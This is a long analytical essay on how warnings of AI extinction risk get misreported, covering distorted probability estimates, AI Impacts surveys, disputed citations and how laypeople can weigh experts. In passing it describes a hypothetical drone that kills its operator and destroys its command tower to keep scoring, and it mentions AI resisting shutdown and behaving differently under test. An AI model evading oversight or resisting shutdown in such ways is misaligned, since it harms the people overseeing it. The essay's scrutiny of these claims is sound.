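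Information Age raises a broader objection to the paperclip story. It jokes that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, since a system intent on using up the planet would presumably not apply for permission. But the serious point still holds: being cleverer doesn't guarantee getting one's way, as with Grace and Young's elephants and beetles.

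Asking for a path also tends to change the subject from loss of control to misuse. The Los Angeles Times says that for many AI researchers the danger lies in people, nations or groups that use AI to wipe out their adversaries. In RAND's bioweapon scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack. The Week reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also began his emailed answers to CBS with "malicious actors" who make new bioweapons, then went on to people who deliberately release rogue AI. Misuse is easier to picture because it has a human villain with a familiar motive. But Coxon was worried about self-improving superintelligence, so a reader who comes away thinking of terrorists has misunderstood that warning.

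### Whether a warning needs a path

Some people who expect catastrophe reject the question of how a superintelligence would kill us. Someone playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which move will beat them. If they could foresee the winning move, they would be as good as the program. Information Age illustrates this view by likening the question to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war, though its author finds the whole reply an "annoying catch-22".

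It is often reasonable to predict an outcome without predicting the route, as when people expect a chess program to win without knowing its moves. The lack of a specific scenario is therefore weak evidence of safety. But people trust the chess program because it has already beaten many strong players at the same game, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity for control of the world. The chess comparison shows that a far more capable opponent wouldn't need to use a method we can foresee, but not that such an opponent will exist or that intelligence counts for as much in the world as it does in chess.

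Arguing that no particular path to disaster matters also has a drawback, because refuting one path then doesn't count against the argument. Xing can explain why the virus wouldn't work and be told that the AI will think of something else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to claims of this kind. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told Scripps News, adding that people need to be able to prove or disprove them. Scripps News makes a similar point with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. A sceptic can ask whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander, and it has neither.

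Khlaaf's demand is fair, but it is too strict when applied to the conclusion. Nobody would be left to record the result if AI killed everyone, and humanity surviving the next ten years would not refute an estimate of 10 percent. Scientists study other catastrophes by testing the parts of a prediction. For example, they can investigate nuclear winter without a nuclear war by studying how soot rises and how long it blocks sunlight.

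Researchers can also test parts of the loss-of-control argument, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off when that would interfere with a task, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, and how quickly automated research speeds up progress. Surprising results on any of these should change people's minds, in either direction. The premise that a superintelligence would prevail over people who resist it is the hardest to test before one exists, so Khlaaf's complaint is strongest there.

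A concrete story doesn't meet her demand by itself. "AI 2027" names months, companies and weapons, but the part where the AI kills nearly everyone would still be hard to test. Chan and colleagues don't describe how people would die, but their paper identifies a quantity that researchers can measure. Journalists who press for a vivid scenario may get a more readable article and learn very little about whether the danger is real. It would often be better to ask what result would change the person's mind, and critics should have to answer that question too.

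According to Business Today, one contributor to MIT Technology Review's analysis argued that no realistic path based on present-day AI capabilities leads to everyone's death. Another was more cautious, noting that some developments people once dismissed as speculative have become increasingly plausible. Both can be right, because the first was describing what AI can do now and the second how quickly that changes. Coxon's warning was about systems that don't exist yet, so the first contributor's point is reassuring about this year but leaves open the risk at the end of the decade.

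## How numbers, quotations and citations change when repeated

When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon's thread, he put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade", but he also called the risk from present models low and said his worry was future superintelligence. The Hindustan Times printed all of this. Several other outlets repeated only the number, and some changed it.

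### Hubinger's 10 percent

Most of the changes are to the period the estimate covers. In September 2026, "within the next decade" most naturally means by September 2036. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in its body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which had only about four years left. The summary also credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", though it was Hubinger's own. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years comes to about 4 percent over the first four, so the summary more than doubles the implied near-term risk.

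The confusion probably began with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans this decade. That time frame is right for Coxon and roughly right for Samuel Marks, who wrote of "the next few years", but wrong for Hubinger. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, makes the reverse mistake and attributes Hubinger's time frame to Coxon. In Turkish, TRT Haber quotes Coxon as saying that developers fear AI could kill humanity within ten years, perhaps because a translator took "the decade" to mean any ten years.

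GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* changed Hubinger's estimate from more than 10 percent to "somewhere around a 10% chance". Hubinger had given a minimum, so if he thought the chance was 30 percent, his statement would be accurate but GZERO's would not.

Words in quotation marks are not always the speaker's exact words. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* puts the phrase "shut it down" in quotation marks in its title, next to a description that wrongly calls Hubinger a "former" Anthropic employee. The article doesn't quote him saying it. The nearest match is a comment from a member of the public, who bet that if AI started giving billionaires' money to the poor, "they'd find a way to shut it down". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) joined two of Hubinger's sentences into one and printed the result as a quotation, though this hardly changed the meaning.

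Hubinger's line about present models matters most, because without it people may think he was talking about the chatbot on their phone. Another commenter quoted by Briefly News wrote, "This means it's already out of control." One comment proves little, but Hubinger's qualification could have prevented this misunderstanding. Briefly News, the L.A. Times and TRT Haber left it out. International Business Times, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline and a short bulletin by the British radio station Gaydio all included it, so lack of space was not the only reason for omitting it.

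Axios also cut the line, but it told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat and explained that the worry was about AI that improves itself. Its report therefore kept the substance of the qualification, which someone comparing it with the original would miss if they looked only for the quoted words.

### Missing conditions

Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, gave a much higher number than Hubinger that week. He had written that the danger of extinction in the next few years was very high unless governments regulated AI or the leading companies slowed down together. When asked for a percentage, he said 70 percent within three years if neither happened, and added that both were still quite possible. The Hindi news site Aaj Tak reported all of this under the headline *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* ("Could the human world end in 3 years?")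 and explained that he was not predicting the end of the world in three years.

The Free Press Journal kept Williams's condition but left out the three years. It also added the condition to Hubinger's estimate, which it reported as more than 10 percent "absent stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown between labs". Hubinger's post contains no such condition.

A conditional probability can be far from a person's overall estimate. Suppose someone agrees with Williams that the risk is 70 percent without regulation or a slowdown, thinks it is 10 percent with either, and considers the two cases equally likely. That person's overall estimate is 40 percent. Someone who accepted the same two figures but thought regulation nearly certain would estimate close to 10 percent, while still agreeing with Williams. A headline that gave the 70 percent figure without its condition would misrepresent both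 people's views.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) dropped two conditions from a quotation by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. Axios printed both. Christiano expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it before alignment had become more reliable, and he added, "If that happens then most people could die." Semafor shortened this to "Most people could die," capitalizing "most" as if it began his sentence.

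In November, Christiano told an audience that trying to build AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover something like a coin flip. He separately estimated a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from going about their lives normally, because they were dead or enslaved "or because of collateral damage". The headline of Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, omits both the 20 percent and the collateral damage. The article opens by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds people get over the next year or so, although Christiano gave the coin flip no date and made it depend on the fastest possible development. Wilkins does quote both statements a few paragraphs later.

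### Hinton's estimates

Geoffrey Hinton has given several estimates of the risk from AI. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* reported that in December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reported that he gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". On BBC Newsnight in September 2026, he said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate".

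Someone who remembered only the percentages might think Hinton had become less worried. But the percentages cover different periods, and comparing them requires converting them to the same one. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* over *T* years and the risk is the same every year, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*T*).

| What Hinton said | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% within 30 years | 3.5 to 7% |
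| 20% within 20 years | about 11% |
| 10% within 10 years | 10% |

Constant risk is a crude assumption, and Hinton would probably reject it, since he expects AI to become more capable. The middle figure also covers catastrophic harm, which may be broader than extinction. But the conversion shows that the 10 percent figure from 2026 is, if anything, more alarming than the 10 to 20 percent figure from 2024.

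On Newsnight Hinton also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* left out that remark and the ten-year period, and reported that he had called 10 percent "a reasonable estimate". The change from "not unreasonable" to "reasonable" matters because people say "not unreasonable" about a figure they wouldn't object to, which may not be their own. The evening before, Hubinger had posted an estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, so Hinton was quite possibly giving his opinion of that estimate. Anyone who lists Hinton and Hubinger as two experts who independently arrived at 10 percent may be counting one estimate twice.

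Politicians soon used both men's warnings. Darren Jones, a former minister in the British government, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. In November Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders was "citing Hinton", and added that Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, without giving a time period or mentioning any doubt. The words it quotes from Sanders contain no number. He asked whether people should not do everything in their power to prevent a catastrophe if leading scientists were concerned about one. Sanders's wording was more careful than the journalist's, but a reader in a hurry would probably remember that he had quoted the odds.

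### "Half of AI researchers"

One of the most repeated claims in the debate is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. AI Impacts told participants that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses".

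Three of the questions concerned extinction. For one, respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave it zero.

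AI Impacts then asked a randomly chosen part of the sample one of two further questions. The general version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. The control version asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, since different people answered the two versions, or that the more specific story may have felt more likely, as it did to the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland.

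The famous claim therefore has some basis. It fits the control version of the question, whose median answer was 10 percent, and nearly fits the finding that 48 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. But someone who wanted to reassure the public could cite the general version and say, just as accurately, that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less.

An invented example with ten researchers shows how much the choice of summary matters. Suppose they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. All of these sentences are then true:

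- The median researcher puts the risk at 5 percent.
- Researchers put the risk at 16.3 percent on average.
- Four in ten researchers see at least a 10 percent chance.
- Six in ten researchers put the chance at 5 percent or less.

The median is the middle of the sorted answers, so it would stay at 5 percent if the most worried researcher changed 80 to 100. Removing the 80 would lower the mean from 16.3 to 9.2 percent. Both figures are correct, but a campaigner will usually prefer the mean and a sceptic the median.

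AI Impacts lists ten places that cited the survey, five of them in the New York Times. The best-known version of the claim comes from "The AI Dilemma", a March 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. They showed a slide stating that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI. They kept the cause and the words "or greater" but left out disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to live on without any power would count as expecting extinction. They also presented best guesses as beliefs, and attributed them to AI researchers in general rather than to the people who answered the survey.

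Later that month Harris and Raskin wrote an opinion article for the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and restored the mention of disempowerment, in brackets. But they wrote that half of more than 700 people had given this answer, when only about 160 had answered the version of the question about human inability to control AI. Because AI Impacts chose those people at random, the smaller number makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

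They also asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10 percent chance of a crash. The image is powerful but doesn't match the survey well. The respondents had published conference papers, and most of them had not built the leading AI systems. They were guessing about future AI, whereas the passenger is about to board a plane that already exists. Aircraft engineers can also calculate the chance of a crash from tests and thousands of earlier flights.

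Earlier that month, Ezra Klein, a columnist at the same newspaper, had used two sentences to quote the control question in full and give its median answer of 10 percent. He left out the general version, which had a lower median, but his readers at least knew which question the researchers had answered.

### Later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with researchers who had published in six venues. It contacted around 20,000 people and 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15 percent. This time it asked three versions of the extinction question, and the medians were again 5 or 10 percent. DailyAI reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On X, AI Impacts itself wrote that about a third to a half gave "over 10%". Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so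 a good share of this group may have answered exactly 10 percent, which "over 10%" excludes.

Critics have objected that worried researchers are more likely to fill in a survey about AI risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Her best evidence is that people who had thought very little or only a little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so people with a special interest in the danger can't be the reason for the result.

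That answers the charge of bias well, but it raises a doubt about what the number means. The lowest option Grace offered was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as the whole group, the 5 percent does not seem to reflect much research, even though the phrase "thousands of AI researchers" suggests that the respondents had studied the question.

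AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("A chance of human extinction exists, says a former researcher at big AI labs"), the median answer to the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10 percent, and the mean was 18 percent. There were 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded.

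The researchers gave their answers a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face, so the doubled estimate was not a reaction to that summer's events, though it could easily be misreported as one. The change in opinion may also be smaller than the doubling suggests. When most people choose round numbers, the median stays at 5 percent until half of them say 10 or more, and then jumps. In 2022, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. If three more people in every hundred had done so, the median for that question would have been at least 10 percent instead of 5.

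AI systems now give this number too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, compares the answers that 241 language models from 33 developers gave to the general question with those of 1,321 AI researchers, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models are probably repeating the estimates of about 10 percent that people constantly repeat in the text they learned from, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 241 more experts.

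### A disputed footnote and an imaginary drone

Citations let readers check whether a claim has drifted from its source, but few readers check, and the source may not support the claim. The pause letter of March 2023 said extensive research had shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Its footnote listed a dozen works, beginning with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. That paper criticises large language models for their environmental cost, for the biases they absorb from their training text, and for producing fluent language that people mistake for understanding.

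Bender protested that the risks in the paper had never been about AI being too powerful. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and ignored harms that were already happening. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how it cited her work. She had argued that present uses of AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she pointed out that AI doesn't have to reach human level to do that. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing people means claiming only that they support that one sentence, not the whole letter.

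Tegmark's rule is the normal one, but it doesn't fully justify the footnote. Bender and her colleagues found serious risks in systems they considered far from human intelligence, so their paper supports the words "profound risks to society" but not the letter's description of the systems that pose them. A reader who saw a dozen references would reasonably assume that all twelve concerned the danger the letter described, but several of the researchers thought that danger was a distraction.

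In a story about a military drone, by contrast, the mistake was in the original. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a drone that scored points in a simulation for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator sometimes told it not to fire, which kept it from scoring, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

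The society published Hamilton's account as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he added that nobody would need to run the test to see that the outcome was plausible. To find the mistake, a journalist would have had to ask the Air Force for evidence of the test, because the news reports matched Hamilton's talk, in which he had described the test as something his team had done.

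As a thought experiment, the drone illustrates instrumental convergence well, since the operator is an obstacle to a machine whose only goal is points. A real simulation would have been evidence that a trained system does find and use the strategy of removing such an obstacle. A thought experiment can't provide that evidence, because its inventor decides what the drone does. After Hamilton's correction, the argument was as strong as it had been before his talk, so the story isn't evidence for either side.

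### Whether to state a p(doom)

Experts can avoid having a probability misquoted by not giving one. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 22-word statement on extinction, but when Fortune (2026) asked her how likely extinction was, she said, "It's not zero," and explained that anything beyond that would be guessing.

Her caution is understandable, because a p(doom) looks like a measurement but there is nothing to measure. Axios reports that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would an aircraft's failure rate. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic and, like Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also objects that such estimates are based on gut feelings.

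Two people can both give a probability of 10 percent while knowing very different amounts, and readers can't tell this from the number alone. If a bag is known to hold ten balls, one of them red, the chance of drawing the red ball is 10 percent, and no expert's opinion should change that estimate. But someone who says that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might halve or double the estimate after reading a single good paper on alignment.

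A percentage doesn't show what "doom" includes. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Washington Times (2026) describes this as a chance of catastrophic consequences that include loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse. International Business Times gives his estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational catastrophe". CryptoSlate's *People deserve to know this threat is coming* gives the same range as the chance of extinction. Someone who gives a 25 percent chance to all very bad outcomes, including mass unemployment, might give extinction only 2 percent.

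Definitions in formal surveys can also get lost when people repeat the findings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study counts a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. A very destructive hurricane can cost that much. Repeating the finding without the definition would badly mislead listeners about what the experts expect.

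There is still a good case for stating a number. Ibrahim's answer, "not zero", is compatible with one chance in a billion, which nobody should worry about, and with one chance in two, which would justify almost any precaution. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10 percent and calls that absurdly high. Without the number, nobody could tell that he and Ibrahim might disagree, or that he considers his own estimate intolerable.

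Grace defends the guesses in her surveys on similar grounds. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and the surveys showed that this claim was false. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on somebody's view of the risks, and that it is better to have that view in the open. But she doesn't consider the forecasts very reliable, and says they should prompt more careful analysis instead of action on the exact figures.

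Numbers also let people check a forecaster's record, at least on nearer-term questions. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, answers the question of whether AI will kill us all with "nobody knows" and then "probably not", though it calls the odds worryingly high. It recommends the surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy. Nobody could score a prediction of extinction that came true, but if a forecaster has repeatedly been too confident about next year's AI, others have a reason to discount their other predictions.

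In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and complains about sweeping predictions that people present "with unwarranted certainty". This is a fair criticism of anyone who says flatly that everyone will die, but it is less fair to Hubinger, who said "more than 10 percent". That estimate leaves plenty of room for being wrong, and the claim would have sounded more certain without the number.

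The charge of false precision is probably easier to answer. Few speakers give a figure as exact as 12.7 percent, and one who is very unsure can give a range, such as 2 to 30 percent, which tells readers much more than "not zero". It is harder to stop other people from repeating the number without saying what it refers to. Williams gave his condition and time period together in one short answer, and a newspaper still left out the time period. Speakers can make this less likely by putting the outcome, date and condition in the same sentence as the number, and by saying what would change their minds. Hubinger could have written that there was more than a 10 percent chance of a future superintelligence killing everyone by 2036, and that present models were not the danger. That wording would have made it a little harder to write a headline saying "this decade".

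## When it is reasonable to trust the person who warns

Most people can't check a speaker's estimate, however carefully it is worded. Few readers know whether automated research will outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, or how much a safety test reveals about a system's goals, so they have to decide whom to believe. Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both know far more about AI than nearly everyone who hears them, but they disagree. Hinton thinks that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, while Huang says there is no chance that the world will end by 2030.

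The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone in this position can have good reasons to prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert too. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had called a layperson's trust in experts necessarily blind. Goldman thinks people can sometimes do better, and he lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
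2. agreement from other experts
3. other people's appraisals of the experts, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman describes his conclusion as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Some later philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with him that novices have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, but is sceptical about assessing the experts instead.

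### What novices can learn from an argument

Arguments are on this list, even though it is meant for people who can't evaluate them, because an expert's case usually includes some statements that outsiders can check. Goldman calls these statements exoteric. One example is that a system can't finish its task while it is off. Goldman calls the other statements esoteric, and they include the estimate by Chan and colleagues of the returns to research effort, which hardly anyone can check.

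Novices can also learn something by watching experts answer each other. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the replies are correct. But this evidence can mislead, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can easily seem better informed than he is.

An exchange of open letters in October 2026 shows the difficulty. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems'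 benchmark scores. He also cited a joke paper that claims to prove machines can never be larger than humans because some things are tall and others are wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Most readers can't check the 80 percent figure, but they can judge the cruise ship example, which is a good answer to the objection about a single quantity. Pinker's point about experiments needs a separate reply. Alexander is very funny, and readers may be tempted to side with him for that reason, so a novice would do well to go through Pinker's objections and note which ones he answers.

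Many public statements don't allow even this kind of comparison. Coxon's thread didn't explain why a superintelligence would kill anyone. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang dismissed the prediction as "not grounded in science", but that phrase doesn't identify which premise he rejects.

### Credentials

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about the risk of extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, Kleine Zeitung reported. Coxon had helped build models, and Delangue's point is that a person can be very good at building a machine without knowing how machines like it will eventually affect the world.

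An expert on building AI is not necessarily an expert on its risks. Roman Yampolskiy (2021) made this point in *AI Risk Skepticism* against AI researchers who dismiss the danger. He wrote that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, although both subjects have a lot to do with buildings. Anyone who accepts this principle has to give less weight to the opinions of sceptical engineers as well as worried ones.

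A defender of Coxon can also reply that the comparison assumes there is a superintelligence equivalent of climate science. Climate scientists can measure the climate and test their models against past temperatures, whereas nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. The closest equivalent to a climate scientist is an alignment researcher such as Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon. But a senior position in alignment research is weak evidence that the danger is real, since the field is young and many people enter it because they already think AI is dangerous. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered their methods and accept what they consider fundamental. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had much less real expertise than their many credentials suggested.

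The better reply is that Coxon's most famous sentence was about what AI developers believe. A technician is a poor source on the climate but a good source on what other technicians say and whether his firm skips inspections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible.

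Delangue's own degrees are in management and business, according to *clement delangue*, a profile by Improve the News Foundation. If only people with the right training may comment on extinction, he may not. But his comparison would be no better or worse if a climate scientist had made it.

It helps to ask who would know each part of a warning. People who build models are well placed to say how quickly the models are improving, and alignment researchers can say how well tests reveal a system's goals. A biologist such as Eric Xing is a much better source than either on whether a virus could kill everyone. Marcus complains that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. This is a good reason to discount their scenarios, but a weaker reason to discount their fears about control. Nobody is an expert on whether a superintelligence would defeat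 people who resisted it.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it strange that a junior researcher's resignation set off the panic. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and thinks they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Bender are right that a job at Anthropic doesn't make someone an authority on human extinction. That is a reason to stop deferring to its employees, but the danger could still be as great as they fear.

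### Why a thousand signatures may count as two

Many people who would dismiss a warning from one engineer take it seriously from a thousand, and in principle they are right to. Suppose a reader thinks the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent warning then doubles the reader's odds.

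| Independent warnings | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Ten warnings, each of them weak evidence, should therefore turn a confident sceptic into a confident believer, provided the experts judged independently, so that each warning doubles the odds. If eight of the ten trusted the other two, they would have repeated those two experts' warnings whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings then add no evidence, and the probability is still about 4 percent.

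Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru does alone. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 40 percent of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

Experts can talk to each other and still provide independent evidence. A researcher who hears Hinton's reasons, looks hard for mistakes in them and finds none adds evidence, because she would probably have disagreed if the reasons were bad. It matters how many signatories did this, but a list of names doesn't show it. Many AI researchers have also read the same few books and worked for the same few companies, so the same person may have influenced them all even if they never influenced each other directly.

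A thousand signatures therefore represent fewer than a thousand independent judgements, though surely more than two. Several of the most prominent signatories spent decades in the field and are used to criticizing each other's work. The assumption that each warning doubles the odds matters at least as much. If experts were only 10 percent more likely to warn when the danger was real, ten fully independent warnings would raise the probability of danger from 1 percent to 2.6 percent.

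The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger, since they also read each other. The larger group isn't automatically more trustworthy, either. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

Another defect of signature lists is that they omit everyone who refused to sign. A survey can include those people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

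Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those figures total 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can take the danger seriously and still think Yudkowsky exaggerates it. But a campaigner who quotes only the first figure will give a very different impression of the respondents from a sceptic who quotes only the second.

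The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

Many respondents did not know the concepts behind the warnings. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in his results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer.

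The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the term for methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, so the 15 percent is about four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. That may be true, but his survey results would probably look much the same if it weren't. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to familiarity. Sceptics may hear the basic idea, find it unconvincing and never learn its name. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are also more likely to believe in it, but that is no reason to think doubters would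 change their minds if they studied it.

The sample may also have created some of the link between familiarity and worry. There were at most about ten safety researchers, and most came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group that knows the terms and worries a lot can produce a weak correlation in the whole sample, even if familiarity makes no difference for everyone else.

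Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. This counts slightly against his explanation, though people can't learn much from one short passage. The response rate was 10 percent, somewhat below those of AI Impacts' first two large surveys, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Field's survey is decent evidence that AI experts disagree and that many of them haven't studied the case for concern, but poor evidence that studying it would persuade them.

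### Interests on both sides

If a novice has nothing else to go on, they should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may all have been honest, since money can influence what even honest people conclude.

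Critics say AI companies gain from warnings about AI. Ball argues that the industry cultivates a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that it implies AI is so dangerous precisely because it is the product of their genius. On this view, a warning also advertises the product's power. Ball adds that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he isn't simply accusing them of lying.

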